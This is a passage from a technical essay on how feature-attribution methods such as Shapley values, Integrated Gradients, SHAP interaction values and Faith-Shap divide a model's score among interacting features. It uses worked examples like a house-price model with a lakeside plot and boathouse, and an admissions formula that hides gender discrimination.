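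Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients in a 2017 paper and wrote in its conclusion that they had "not addressed the interactions between the input features".

### Different methods, different splits

The agreement ends when one factor in a product has a power. Take x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). Neither feature alone raises the score above 0, and both together raise it to 1, so the whole score is interaction and the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Integrated Gradients gives

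IG₁ = ∫₀¹ α² dα = 1/3 and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ 2α² dα = 2/3.

The formula is equivalent to x₁ × x₂ × x₂. Integrated Gradients gives each of the three factors a third of the credit, so x₂ gets two thirds. In general, with a baseline of zero, it divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. This also explains why the shares for √u × x₂ in the second section were 1/3 and 2/3, since the exponents are 1/2 and 1.

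For features that are either present or absent, the exponent doesn't affect any real prediction, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Squaring boathouse in the price model's term 30,000 × lakeside × boathouse would leave each house's predicted price the same. Integrated Gradients would still split the 30,000 dollars differently in the two versions, because it evaluates the model with both features at values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5. The table shows several ways to divide the 30,000 dollars that all satisfy completeness.

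| Rule for the 30,000 | Lakeside plot | Boathouse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts (Shapley value) | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| In proportion to the separate effects | 85,714 | 14,286 |
| All to the boathouse, as the later addition | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| All to the lakeside plot, as the later addition | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, plain product | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| Integrated Gradients, boathouse squared | 70,000 | 30,000 |

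The second row uses the proportional Shapley value, which *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) presents as an alternative to the equal split. This value is undefined for x₁x₂ with a zero baseline, because both separate effects are zero. The third row fits the argument that the plot was there before anyone could build a boathouse on it.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) classifies attribution methods by how they divide interactions among features. It shows that, given a fixed baseline, any model can be broken into a unique sum of pure effects of single features and pure interactions, which it calls synergies. Under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method for smooth models is fully determined by how it divides products of powers. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches a similar result for a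 wider range of methods. It proves that all fourteen compute weighted sums of separate and joint effects, and that they differ in the weights. It adds that some of these weights are unreasonable, so not all splits are equally good.

There can be good reasons for an unequal split. Il Idrissi and colleagues divide the variance of x₁ + x₂ among three features with equal variances. The model does not use the third feature, which is correlated with the first. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley shares are 34, 50 and 16 percent. A rule that divides the variance in proportion to the features' own effects gives 50, 50 and 0, which is more useful for finding features that the model does not need. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) calls the equal split "less informative" because every member of an interaction receives the same amount. It divides each feature's change into small steps and averages what each step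 adds to the interaction. As the steps shrink, the result approaches the split along a straight line, which is 1/3 and 2/3 for x₁x₂².

The choice between the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients may not matter much for some tabular models. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks on 10,000 simulated cases and compared the two methods on 100 inputs. For data from an additive formula, the methods should agree exactly, but they differed slightly because the fitted network had small interactions that the formula lacked. For data from a formula with several kinds of interaction, including x₃x₄² and a maximum of two features, Feng and colleagues judged the differences "not excessively big". They recommend the Shapley value because it also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. The simulations covered only two formulas with at most eight features, and the difference between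 the two methods does not measure how much both of them hide interactions.

The amount of interaction to split also depends on the baseline. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the whole score is interaction when the baseline is (0, 0). From (0.5, 0.5), the score rises by 0.75. Each feature contributes 0.25 of this alone, and the remaining 0.25 is interaction. From (1, 0), there is no interaction. Sarpong and Commey use the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) to show that attributions can disagree even when no method has made an error. The features receive 1/2 each from (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from (1, 0), because x₁ already has its final value there.

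### Where the equal split comes from

Among the Shapley axioms, additivity extends the equal split to every interaction. Any value function can be written as a sum of simple functions, each with a non-zero dividend for only one set of features. In each simple function, features outside that set get nothing under the dummy axiom, and its members get equal shares under symmetry and efficiency. Under additivity, each feature's attribution for the whole function is the sum of its attributions for the simple functions.

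In their 2020 critique of Shapley values, Kumar and colleagues object to relying on the additivity axiom. They quote the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as the symmetry and dummy axioms. Adding two games has no obvious meaning for most models, unless the model is a sum.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that without the additivity axiom, a method could give the same attribution to every feature that has any effect. In the house model from the first section, area, age and bathrooms would each get 25,000 dollars, even though the bathroom lowered the price. Additivity rules this out for linear models, but they argue that for some nonlinear models the Shapley value is just as uninformative as equal attribution is for linear ones.

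One example is the product from the previous section. When its d features are independent and average zero, each gets 1/d of the score, whatever its value. With two features, a = 10 and b = 0.1, adding 0.1 to a raises the product from 1 to 1.01, while adding 0.1 to b doubles it. The attributions are equal, so they don't show which change would have the larger effect.

Whether this counts against the equal split depends on how one measures a change. Raising either a or b by 10 percent raises the product by 10 percent, and setting either to zero makes the product zero. The two factors have the same effect in these respects, so an equal split is a reasonable summary. It fails only when the goal is to compare the effects of equal absolute changes in a and b.

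### Interactions that hide a feature

A negative interaction can cancel a feature's separate effect. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues illustrate this in *Shapley Residuals* with a college that bases admission only on gender and department:

f = g + d − 2gd.

Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 for physics and −1 for history. The college admits applicants whose score is above 0. The variables g and d are independent, and each averages zero.

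A woman who applies to physics has a score of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and the college rejects her. Knowing only her gender raises the expected score from 0 to 1, and so does knowing only her department. The dividends are therefore 1 for gender, 1 for department and −2 for the pair. Splitting the pair's −2 equally leaves gender and department with 1 − 1 = 0 each. The other applicants' attributions are calculated the same way.

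| Applicant | Score | Decision | Gender | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, physics | 0 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Man, physics | 2 | Admit | 0 | 2 |
| Woman, history | 2 | Admit | 2 | 0 |
| Man, history | −4 | Reject | −2 | −2 |

The two physics applicants differ only in gender, and the college admits one and rejects the other, yet gender has an attribution of 0 for both. The man's entire score is attributed to his department, which is the same as the woman's. An auditor who looked only at physics applicants would find no sign of discrimination in the gender column. Comparing the woman with a man in the same department, as suggested in the previous section for discrimination, would attribute the full −2 to gender.

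For Shapley values based on interventions, *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature with no causal effect on the output must receive zero, but a feature that receives zero can still have a causal effect.

It is harder to say how often interactions matter this much in real models. *InstaSHAP* suggests checking how well a model without interactions can do the same task. On a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals, a purely additive model left 17.4 percent of the variation in demand unexplained, compared with 6.6 percent for a neural network. Adding terms for small groups of features reduced the additive model's figure to 6.2 percent. Much of the gain came from the interaction between hour and working day, since people ride at different times on weekends. When predicting which tree species covers a plot of land, an additive model was right 72.4 percent of the time and a neural network 80.4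 percent.

The gap was largest for photographs of birds from 200 species. A network that could combine all parts of an image identified the species correctly in 65.0 percent of photographs. A version that added up separate scores for each patch of the image reached 33.2 percent, and one that used blocks of three by three patches reached 46.8 percent. *InstaSHAP* treats such gaps as a warning that SHAP oversimplifies the model. The warning is sound, but the gap does not measure how wrong any particular attribution is. The paper acknowledges that some of the gap may also come from the design of the patch-based networks.

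### Measuring what the Shapley value leaves out

Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose the Shapley residual, a diagnostic for single predictions. It uses Ari Stern and Alexander Tettenhorst's geometric description of the Shapley value, in which each set of features S is a corner of a cube, labelled with its value v(S). Two features give a square with four corners, three give an ordinary cube with eight, and n give a hypercube with 2ⁿ. An edge joins two sets that differ by one feature, and the difference between their labels is that feature's marginal contribution.

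A feature that does not interact contributes the same amount on every edge that adds it. In f₂, x₁ contributes 1 on all four of its edges, but x₂ contributes 0 on the two edges where x₃ is absent and 2 on the two where x₃ is present.

To compute the residual for one feature, we keep its contributions on its own edges and set all other edges to zero. We then give the corners new labels, with 0 for the empty set, chosen so that the differences between labels along the edges match these values with the smallest sum of squared errors. The new label of the corner with all features present is the feature's Shapley value, and the errors on the edges form the residual.

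For the lakeside plot, the best labels are $0 for neither feature, $67,500 for the plot, −$7,500 for the boathouse and $75,000 for both.

| Edge | Value to match | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither → plot | 60 | 67.5 | −7.5 |
| Boathouse → both | 90 | 82.5 | +7.5 |
| Neither → boathouse | 0 | −7.5 | +7.5 |
| Plot → both | 0 | 7.5 | −7.5 |

The last label, 75, is the Shapley value. The length of the residual, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 15, or half the interaction. The boathouse's residual has the same length. A length of 15 is small relative to the plot's contributions of 60 and 90 but large relative to the boathouse's 10 and 40, so the boathouse's attribution is a less reliable guide to what the feature does alone. Kumar and colleagues rescale the residuals in their experiments to make such comparisons easier. For the woman who applies to physics,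 both residuals have length 1 even though both attributions are zero.

Residuals also add up over sets of features. In f₂, the residual of x₁ is zero, while x₂ and x₃ have nonzero residuals that sum to zero. This means that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 20,560 records from an office. They trained a small decision tree to predict from the hour and the light level whether the room was occupied, and it scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They then computed attributions and residuals for 1,000 test cases. In one group of cases, the attributions for light were near zero but the residuals were large.

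A case from this group has a light level of 320 at 10 o'clock. The average prediction is 0.24. Knowing only the hour gives 0.25, knowing only the light level gives 0.40, and knowing both gives 0.01. (The paper's text gives this last prediction as 0.25, but only 0.01 fits the contributions in its diagram.) Knowing the light level therefore adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is known. These two effects average −0.04, which looks negligible, although each changes the prediction considerably.

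With a conditional value function, correlated data produce residuals even in an additive model. For the model 3a + b from the previous section, with both features at 1 and a correlation of 0.8, each residual has length 1.6. The same model has no residuals with a marginal value function. A reader needs to know which value function was used to tell whether a residual comes from the model or from the data.

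The method also needs the values of all 2ⁿ feature sets, which restricts it to about 20 or 30 features. The length of a residual does not show whether features reinforce or duplicate each other, because interactions of +30,000 and −30,000 dollars give the same length. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether residuals help people make better decisions, and they warn that users may misunderstand residuals just as they misunderstand Shapley values.

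### Shares and interventions

There is a good argument for the equal split when the question is how to share out a total. Neither the lakeside plot nor the boathouse produces any of the extra 30,000 dollars by itself, and removing either one loses all of it. Nothing in the four values of v(S) justifies giving one feature a larger share of this amount. Averaging over all orders also avoids assuming that one feature comes first. Someone with a reason to favor one feature, such as the plot having come before the boathouse, can use a different rule, as Il Idrissi and colleagues encourage. They think completeness is the only one of the usual axioms that clearly matters for explaining a model.

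This defence does not cover questions about the effect of changing a feature. *Shapley Sets* illustrates this with f₂, where equal attributions are sensible as shares of the change from 0 to 3, but changing x₂ or x₃ would have twice the effect of changing x₁. Adding a feature to the reference yields only that feature's own dividend, while removing it from the actual input loses the full dividend of every set that contains it. The Shapley value counts the same dividends as the removal but divides each by the size of its set.

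| Question about f₂ at (1, 1, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the feature add to the baseline? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| What is its share of the change? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| What is lost if it returns to the baseline? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Only the shares add up to 3, the total to be attributed, but for x₂ and x₃ the share matches neither change. The gap grows with the number of features involved. In a product of ten features that are all 1, each has a share of 0.1, but setting any one of them to zero removes the entire score.

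Even without interactions, a feature's share of the score can differ from the effect of changing that feature. Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model with one feature, 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average score is 0, so a person with x = 1 has a score of 2 and an attribution of 2. This person might conclude that a higher x would raise the score, but at x = 2 the score falls to 1.

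They also doubt that people always want shares of credit when they ask for an explanation. They cite an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton about beetles that grow long wings if they live at certain temperatures and have either of two mutations. For a beetle with one of the mutations, the equal split gives half the credit to the temperature and half to the mutation. Lipton argues that the temperature is the better explanation, because no beetle grows long wings without it, whereas the other mutation could have replaced the one the beetle has. The split cannot reflect this if the second mutation is absent from both the beetle and the reference, because the value function is then never evaluated with that mutation present.

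*Shapley Sets* avoids splitting interactions arbitrarily by finding groups of features that interact and giving each group a single attribution. For f₂, it gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃. This is accurate for anyone who can change the whole group at once. But groups merge whenever they share a feature. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, for example, all three features form one group, although x₁ and x₃ do not interact. If such links connect every feature in a model, the method attributes the entire change in the score to one group, which is complete but explains nothing about the individual features.

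## How can interactions be measured directly?

An attribution method can assign separate values to pairs and larger sets of features, so that joint effects aren't hidden in the values for single features. With two features this is easy. In the lakeside example, the plot is assigned 60,000 dollars, the boathouse 10,000 and the pair the remaining 30,000. With more features, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are present, so a single number for the pair has to combine several values.

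### The same pair in different company

Suppose the score is x₁x₂x₃, all three features are 1 and the baseline is zero. The double difference for x₁ and x₂ is 0 when x₃ is absent, because the score stays at 0 whether or not they are added. When x₃ is present, the double difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Both values are correct, because the double difference depends on which other features are present.

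The general form of the double difference is the discrete derivative. For a pair i and j, added to a set T of features already present, it is

Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T).

For three or more features, it is an alternating sum of the same kind. When T is empty, it equals the dividend from the previous section.

The oldest interaction index is an average of these differences. Owen proposed it for pairs in 1972, and Grabisch and Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999 under the name Shapley interaction index. For a pair, the two features are tied together and shuffled with the others, and the index is the average discrete derivative at the set of features that come before the pair. In the product, x₃ comes before the pair in half of the orderings, so the index is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

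This index satisfies three of the Shapley axioms: linearity (additivity plus proportional scaling), symmetry and dummy. It also follows a recursive rule, under which the value of a pair (i, j) equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. For the product, these two Shapley values are 1/2 and 0.

But the index does not satisfy completeness. The three single features have Shapley values of 1/3 each, which already sum to the full score of 1, and the three pairs add another 3/2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the excess grows with the number of interacting features. In a product of n features, the pairs alone sum to n/2, so with 20 features they sum to ten times the score.

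### Restoring the total

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, restored completeness for pairs. Their SHAP interaction values form a table with one row and one column per feature. Each pair's index is split into two equal halves, one on each side of the diagonal. The diagonal holds a feature's main effect, which is its SHAP value minus the other entries in its row. For the lakeside example, in thousands of dollars, this gives

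| | Lakeside plot | Boathouse | Row sum (SHAP value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakeside plot | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Boathouse | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The table entry for the pair is 15, which a reader has to double to get the interaction of 30. For decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues compute the table exactly by running their fast SHAP algorithm twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent.

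The main effect is what remains of a feature's SHAP value after subtracting its share of the interactions, and it can be negative even if the feature never lowers the score. In the product, x₁ has a SHAP value of 1/3 and belongs to two pairs, each with an index of 1/2. Half of each index goes to x₁, so its main effect is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this using the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect main effects of 1. They report 1 − c/3, but the subtraction gives 1 − c/6. Their objection still holds, although the main effects turn negative when c exceeds 6, not 3 as they say.

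*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) extends the idea from pairs to sets of any size up to n. Its n-Shapley values are ordinary Shapley values for n = 1 and SHAP interaction values for n = 2, except that each pair's two halves are added into one number. Each increase in n adds the Shapley interaction index for sets of the new size and corrects the values of smaller sets so that the total stays the same. For the product, going from n = 2 to n = 3 gives the triple a value of 1. The correction subtracts 1/2 from each pair and adds 1/6 to each single feature, which had a value of −1/6. The pairs and single features are then all zero, and the triple holds the entire three-way interaction.

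In the Shapley-Taylor index, introduced by Dhamdhere and colleagues, the user chooses a maximum set size k. Sets smaller than k get their dividend, while sets of size k also get a share of all larger interactions. With k = 2, a pair's value is the discrete derivative at the set of features that come before both members of the pair, averaged over all orderings of the features. In the product, x₃ comes before both x₁ and x₂ in a third of all orderings, so that pair gets 1/3, and by symmetry so do the other pairs. Each single feature gets its dividend, which is 0.

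*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) treats the problem as a regression. It assigns a number to each single feature and each pair so that, for every set S, the numbers for the features and pairs inside S add up as closely as possible to v(S). The fit must be exact for the full set and the empty set. The other sets are weighted so that the regression gives the ordinary Shapley value when only single features get numbers. For the product, the best fit gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature −1/6.

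| Index, sets of at most two | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values (n = 2) | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the regression view, a positive value for each pair makes the sum for any two features higher than their true score of 0. The single features get negative values because these reduce the error.

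| Features present | True score | Shapley-Taylor sum | Faith-Shap sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Over the six sets with one or two features, the squared errors add up to 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/6 for Faith-Shap. The −1/6 is therefore a correction term in an approximation and does not describe what x₁ does alone.

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree here only because there are three features. For a product of four features, n-Shapley values are 1/3 for each pair and −1/4 for each single feature, while Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and −1/5, and Shapley-Taylor gives 1/6 and 0.

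### Why several indices can be right

The Shapley axioms determine a unique attribution when only single features are given values, but not when pairs are given values too. By symmetry, all three single features in the product must have the same value s, and all three pairs must have the same value p. Completeness requires only that 3s + 3p = 1, which does not determine s and p. Each index in the table below therefore needs a further rule.

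| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Completeness over all sets | Rule that settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Kept | Given up | Recursive rule |
| n-Shapley values | Kept | Kept | The largest sets keep their Shapley interaction index |
| Shapley-Taylor | Kept | Kept | Large interactions go only to sets of the maximum size |
| Faith-Shap | Kept | Kept | Closest fit to v(S) |

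Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive rule and the Shapley-Taylor rule less natural than the original axioms, and they prefer closeness of fit. But their index also depends on a choice of how much weight each set gets in the regression. With equal weights on all sets, the same procedure produces a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which does not satisfy completeness.

The choice of index can even change the sign of a pair's interaction. Tsai and colleagues give the example of eleven people and a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, but every pair in the group loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. Under every complete index, the values sum to the same payoff of 5.5, and each pair's value is a weighted average of the same double differences. Working through the example shows that only the weights differ.

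| Others already present | Double difference for a pair | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.9 | 10% | 18.2% | 4.5% |
| One | −1.1 | 10% | 16.4% | 8.2% |
| Two to nine | −0.1 | 80% | 65.5% | 87.3% |
| Weighted average | | 0 | +0.1 | −0.091 |

The first two people reinforce each other strongly because neither can do the task alone. Once the task is under way, two more people only get in each other's way. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small groups, so it indicates cooperation, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to medium-sized groups, so it indicates friction. The two effects cancel exactly in the Shapley interaction index.

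Tsai and colleagues expect a value near −0.1 and count the other two as failures. That is reasonable if the question is what happens in a typical group, but not if it is why a person working alone produces nothing. Their second version of the example is stronger evidence against Shapley-Taylor. If each pair loses 0.2, all eleven people together produce 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor then gives zero to every person and every pair, although a group of five produces 3.

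Faith-Shap also gives awkward results in some cases, such as a majority vote among three features, which is 1 when at least two are present. Any two features have an interaction of +1 when the third is absent, because both are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either one is enough. Faith-Shap weights the two cases equally, so each pair gets 0 and each single feature gets 1/3, as if the features' effects added up. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this more intuitive because no single vote can decide the outcome on its own.

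All three complete indices agree if the maximum set size is at least the number of features in the largest interaction in the value function, because they then equal the dividends. However, a larger maximum makes the explanation longer. With 20 features, raising it from two to three adds 1,140 triples to the 190 pairs.

In practice, many of the strongest interactions may involve only two features. In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) fitted random forests, boosted trees and neural networks to simulated data with eight features and known interactions. Second-order n-Shapley values, which Oh calls k-SII, ranked the true pairs at the top with a precision of 94 to 95 percent. SHAP interaction values reached 91 percent on the tree models. Most of the formulas that generated the data had no interactions among more than two features, so the test provides little evidence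 about cases where the indices disagree.

In text, such indices can detect phrases whose meaning differs from the sum of their words' meanings. Tsai and colleagues explained a model that rates film reviews and found an interaction of +0.818 between "never" and "forgot", each of which is negative on its own. The interaction between "only" and "good", both positive on their own, was −0.375. Dhamdhere and colleagues report +0.778 for the negation in "won't be disappointed" in another review model. Their figure is a fraction of the total change in the score, while those from Tsai and colleagues are in the units of the model's output, so the two papers' figures can't be compared directly.

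### Second derivatives and Integrated Hessians

For differentiable models, the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is the calculus version of the double difference. It measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other increases. It is zero everywhere if the model adds the two features' effects.

The unit of a mixed derivative depends on the units of both inputs. If the house model had an extra term that made every square metre worth 500 dollars more for each bathroom, the mixed derivative would be 500 dollars per square metre per bathroom, or 46 dollars per square foot per bathroom. Ranking pairs of features by their mixed derivatives therefore has the same problem as ranking single features by their gradients, except that the ranking depends on two arbitrary input units per score instead of one.

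Integrated Hessians removes the input units by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The attribution of feature i is itself a function of the input, so one can attribute it in turn to every feature j. For two different features the result is

IHᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

The two factors in front cancel the units of the inputs, so the result is in dollars. As with SHAP interaction values, the entries form a symmetric table, each row sums to its feature's ordinary attribution, and the whole table sums to the change in the score.

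In Integrated Hessians, however, the diagonal can include part of an interaction, so a large diagonal entry is not evidence that a feature acts alone. For x₁x₂ at (3, 2) with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 3. Applying the same method again splits each 3 evenly, which puts 1.5 in all four cells. The two off-diagonal cells add up to 3, although the whole change of 6 is interaction. SHAP interaction values put 3 in each off-diagonal cell and 0 on the diagonal. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), Integrated Hessians gives a total of 2/9 to each pair of features and 1/9 to each single feature.

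In the extended house model, the house is 20 square metres larger than average and has half a bathroom less. The double difference is 500 × 20 × (−0.5) = −5,000 dollars, and measuring area in square feet gives the same result. Integrated Hessians assigns −2,500 dollars of this to the off-diagonal entries and the rest to the diagonal entries for area and bathrooms.

The method also fails on piecewise linear models. A ReLU network is linear between its kinks, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. The same is true of min(x₁, x₂), even though its double difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 1. Users can replace the ReLUs with a smooth curve before computing the table, but this explains a slightly different model. Indices based on v(S) avoid the problem because they compare scores instead of slopes.

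### Splitting the model into a sum

The indices so far explain one prediction. An older approach splits the whole function into a constant, one curve for each feature, one surface for each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature and has no interaction terms. Many people consider such models interpretable because every curve can be plotted.

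Once the sum includes pairs, it is no longer unique. The function x₁x₂ is a pure pair term, but it also equals

(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + 2x₂ − 2,

which has a curve for each feature and a smaller pair term. The formula on the page does not settle how much of a model is interaction.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) chooses one version by requiring every term to average to zero over each of its own features. If the features are independent, this gives

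- f₀ = E[f],
- fᵢ = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀,
- fᵢⱼ = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + f₀.

The last line is the double difference again, with averages as the value function. If x₁ and x₂ have means of 2 and 1, the function x₁x₂ splits as in the second version above, except that the two curves are centred. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add to the variance of the model's output. If each feature has a variance of 1, the curve for x₁ contributes 1, the curve for x₂ contributes 4 and the interaction contributes 1, which is a sixth of the total. If both means were zero, the interaction would account for all of the variance. Dependent features need a more general version of the zero-average conditions.

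Friedman's H-statistic turns the pair term into a single number for a whole dataset. It uses partial dependence, the average prediction when one or two features are set to given values and the others vary as in the data. With every partial dependence PD centred at zero, the formula is

H²ᵢⱼ = Σ (PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ)² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²,

where the sums run over the cases in the data. It gives the share of the pair's joint effect that is interaction. For x₁x₂ it is 1/6 with means of 2 and 1, and 1 with means of zero.

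The H-statistic has no unit, which makes it easy to compare between models, but it doesn't show how large an effect is. In the model 1,000x₃ + 0.001x₁x₂, where the features have zero means, the pair x₁ and x₂ gets the maximum value of 1 although it hardly affects any prediction. In Oh's test, the H-statistic ranked the true pairs first for the random forests, but its precision was only 54 percent for boosted trees and 15 percent for neural networks. One reason is probably that fitted models contain many tiny accidental effects, and dividing one tiny number by another can produce a large share. The indices measured in the model's own units ranked the true pairs first for all three kinds of model when averaged over cases.

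Bordt and von Luxburg connect this tradition with the Shapley value. If v(S) depends only on the values of the features in S, as it does for both marginal and conditional value functions, the dividends of v are terms that sum exactly to the model, a decomposition they call the Shapley-GAM. The n-Shapley values reproduce it when n equals the number of features, and ordinary Shapley values divide each of its terms equally among the features involved.

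If a model is purely additive and the value function is marginal, a plot of a feature's SHAP values traces the feature's own curve exactly, shifted to average zero, even when the features are correlated. With interactions, the points scatter around a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg show this for a model that predicts income from ten features by comparing each person with similar people in the data. The values for age scatter widely at n = 1, less at n = 2 and n = 4, and fall on a single curve at n = 10. Vertical scatter in such a plot is therefore a sign of interaction, although with a conditional value function it may come from correlated data instead.

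The same result holds for larger interactions. When a model contains no interaction of more than n features, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap with maximum interaction size n all recover the model as a sum. But the sum depends on the value function. Marginal and conditional backgrounds give different curves for the same model, though both sets of curves add up to the same predictions.

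### The reference decides what counts as interaction

The previous section used x₁x₂ to show that the amount of interaction depends on the baseline. For a single baseline (r₁, r₂), the interaction in this function is (x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂). The table shows how the explanation of the same score, 6 at the point (3, 2), differs across four baselines.

| Baseline | Score there | x₁ alone adds | x₂ alone adds | Interaction | Total change |
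|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The size of the interaction depends on the starting point. Starting from (0, 0), the interaction accounts for all of the change of 6. Starting from (2, 1), it accounts for only 1 of the change of 4, and starting from (4, 1), it is negative. The mixed second derivative, however, is 1 in every row.

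Averages over a background behave the same way. For a term c·xᵢxⱼ with independent features, Oh gives the expected interaction as c(xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ), where μᵢ and μⱼ are the means. A negative c therefore produces a positive interaction for anyone above average on one feature and below average on the other.

In a medical example from Lundberg and colleagues, the size of the interaction depends heavily on the baseline, even though the model looks like a pure interaction. A small decision tree predicts a risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, and each of the four symptom combinations makes up a quarter of the data. If the baseline is someone with neither symptom, the whole 80 is interaction. The baseline can also be the average risk, which is 20. Knowing that someone has one of the symptoms raises the expected risk to 40, and knowing that they have both raises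 it to 80. Each symptom then has a separate effect of 20, and the interaction is only 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20.

Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points above average between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is what the Shapley value gives. But participants could not assign any of the 60 points to the combination of symptoms, so their answers do not show how many they would have attributed to interaction.

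A statement such as "income and age interact by 12 points" therefore needs a baseline and an output scale, since a change of scale can remove some interactions. If the model adds the effects of two features, their interaction is zero from every baseline, but a zero from one baseline may only mean that one of the features is at its baseline value. Whether a model combines two features at all can be tested by trying several baselines or by looking at the absolute size of the interaction over many cases.

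### Credit for a group is not interaction

Some methods assign numbers to sets of features without isolating the interaction. Joint Shapley values let features arrive in groups up to a maximum size, with each permitted group equally likely to arrive next. A set's value is the average change in the score when exactly that set arrives together.

With three features and groups of at most two, the first arrival can be any of three single features or three pairs, each with probability 1/6. In the product x₁x₂x₃, a pair completes the product only if the third feature arrived first. The pair then arrives next with probability 1/3, so its value is 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18. A single feature completes the product if the other two arrived before it, either as a pair (probability 1/6) or one at a time in either order (1/18 each), so its value is 1/6 + 1/18 + 1/18 = 5/18. The six values sum to 1, but the three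 pairs together receive only 1/6 of the score, even though no feature can produce any of it alone.

In the additive model x₁ + x₂ + x₃, by contrast, each pair gets 4/9 and each single feature 5/9. The pairs have positive values because adding two features at once adds both of their separate effects. Joint Shapley values suit questions about bundles, such as how much a questionnaire page with two items contributes, but they don't show whether the items interact.

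*Shapley Sets*, introduced in the previous section, derives the groups from the model. It finds three groups worth 1 each in the additive model and one group worth 1 in the product.

A third option is to choose the groups in advance and treat each as one feature, such as all the columns that describe a person's income. As the example of copied columns showed, a group's Shapley value is usually not the sum of its members' values. In the product, x₁ and x₂ get 1/3 each, but together they get only 1/2 when merged into one feature. The Banzhaf value, which gives every set of other features equal weight, avoids this mismatch. It gives each feature in the product 1/4 and the merged pair 1/2, but the three single values sum to 3/4 instead of 1. Users therefore have to choose between values that sum to the score and values that do not depend on how the features are grouped.

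### What the sign of an interaction leaves open

Oh argues that a negative interaction, which people often read as redundancy, can also come from the opposite situation, in which one feature switches another off.

In this example, two independent features, x₁ and x₂, are each "high" half the time. The first model returns 1 if at least one feature is high, and the input being explained has both high. The second model returns 1 only if both features are high, and the input being explained has x₁ high and x₂ low. When a feature is absent, the model's output is averaged over that feature's values in the data.

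| | Either is enough, both high | Both needed, only x₁ high |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| v(1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| v(2) | 1 | 0 |
| v(12) | 1 | 0 |
| Interaction | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.125 | −0.375 |

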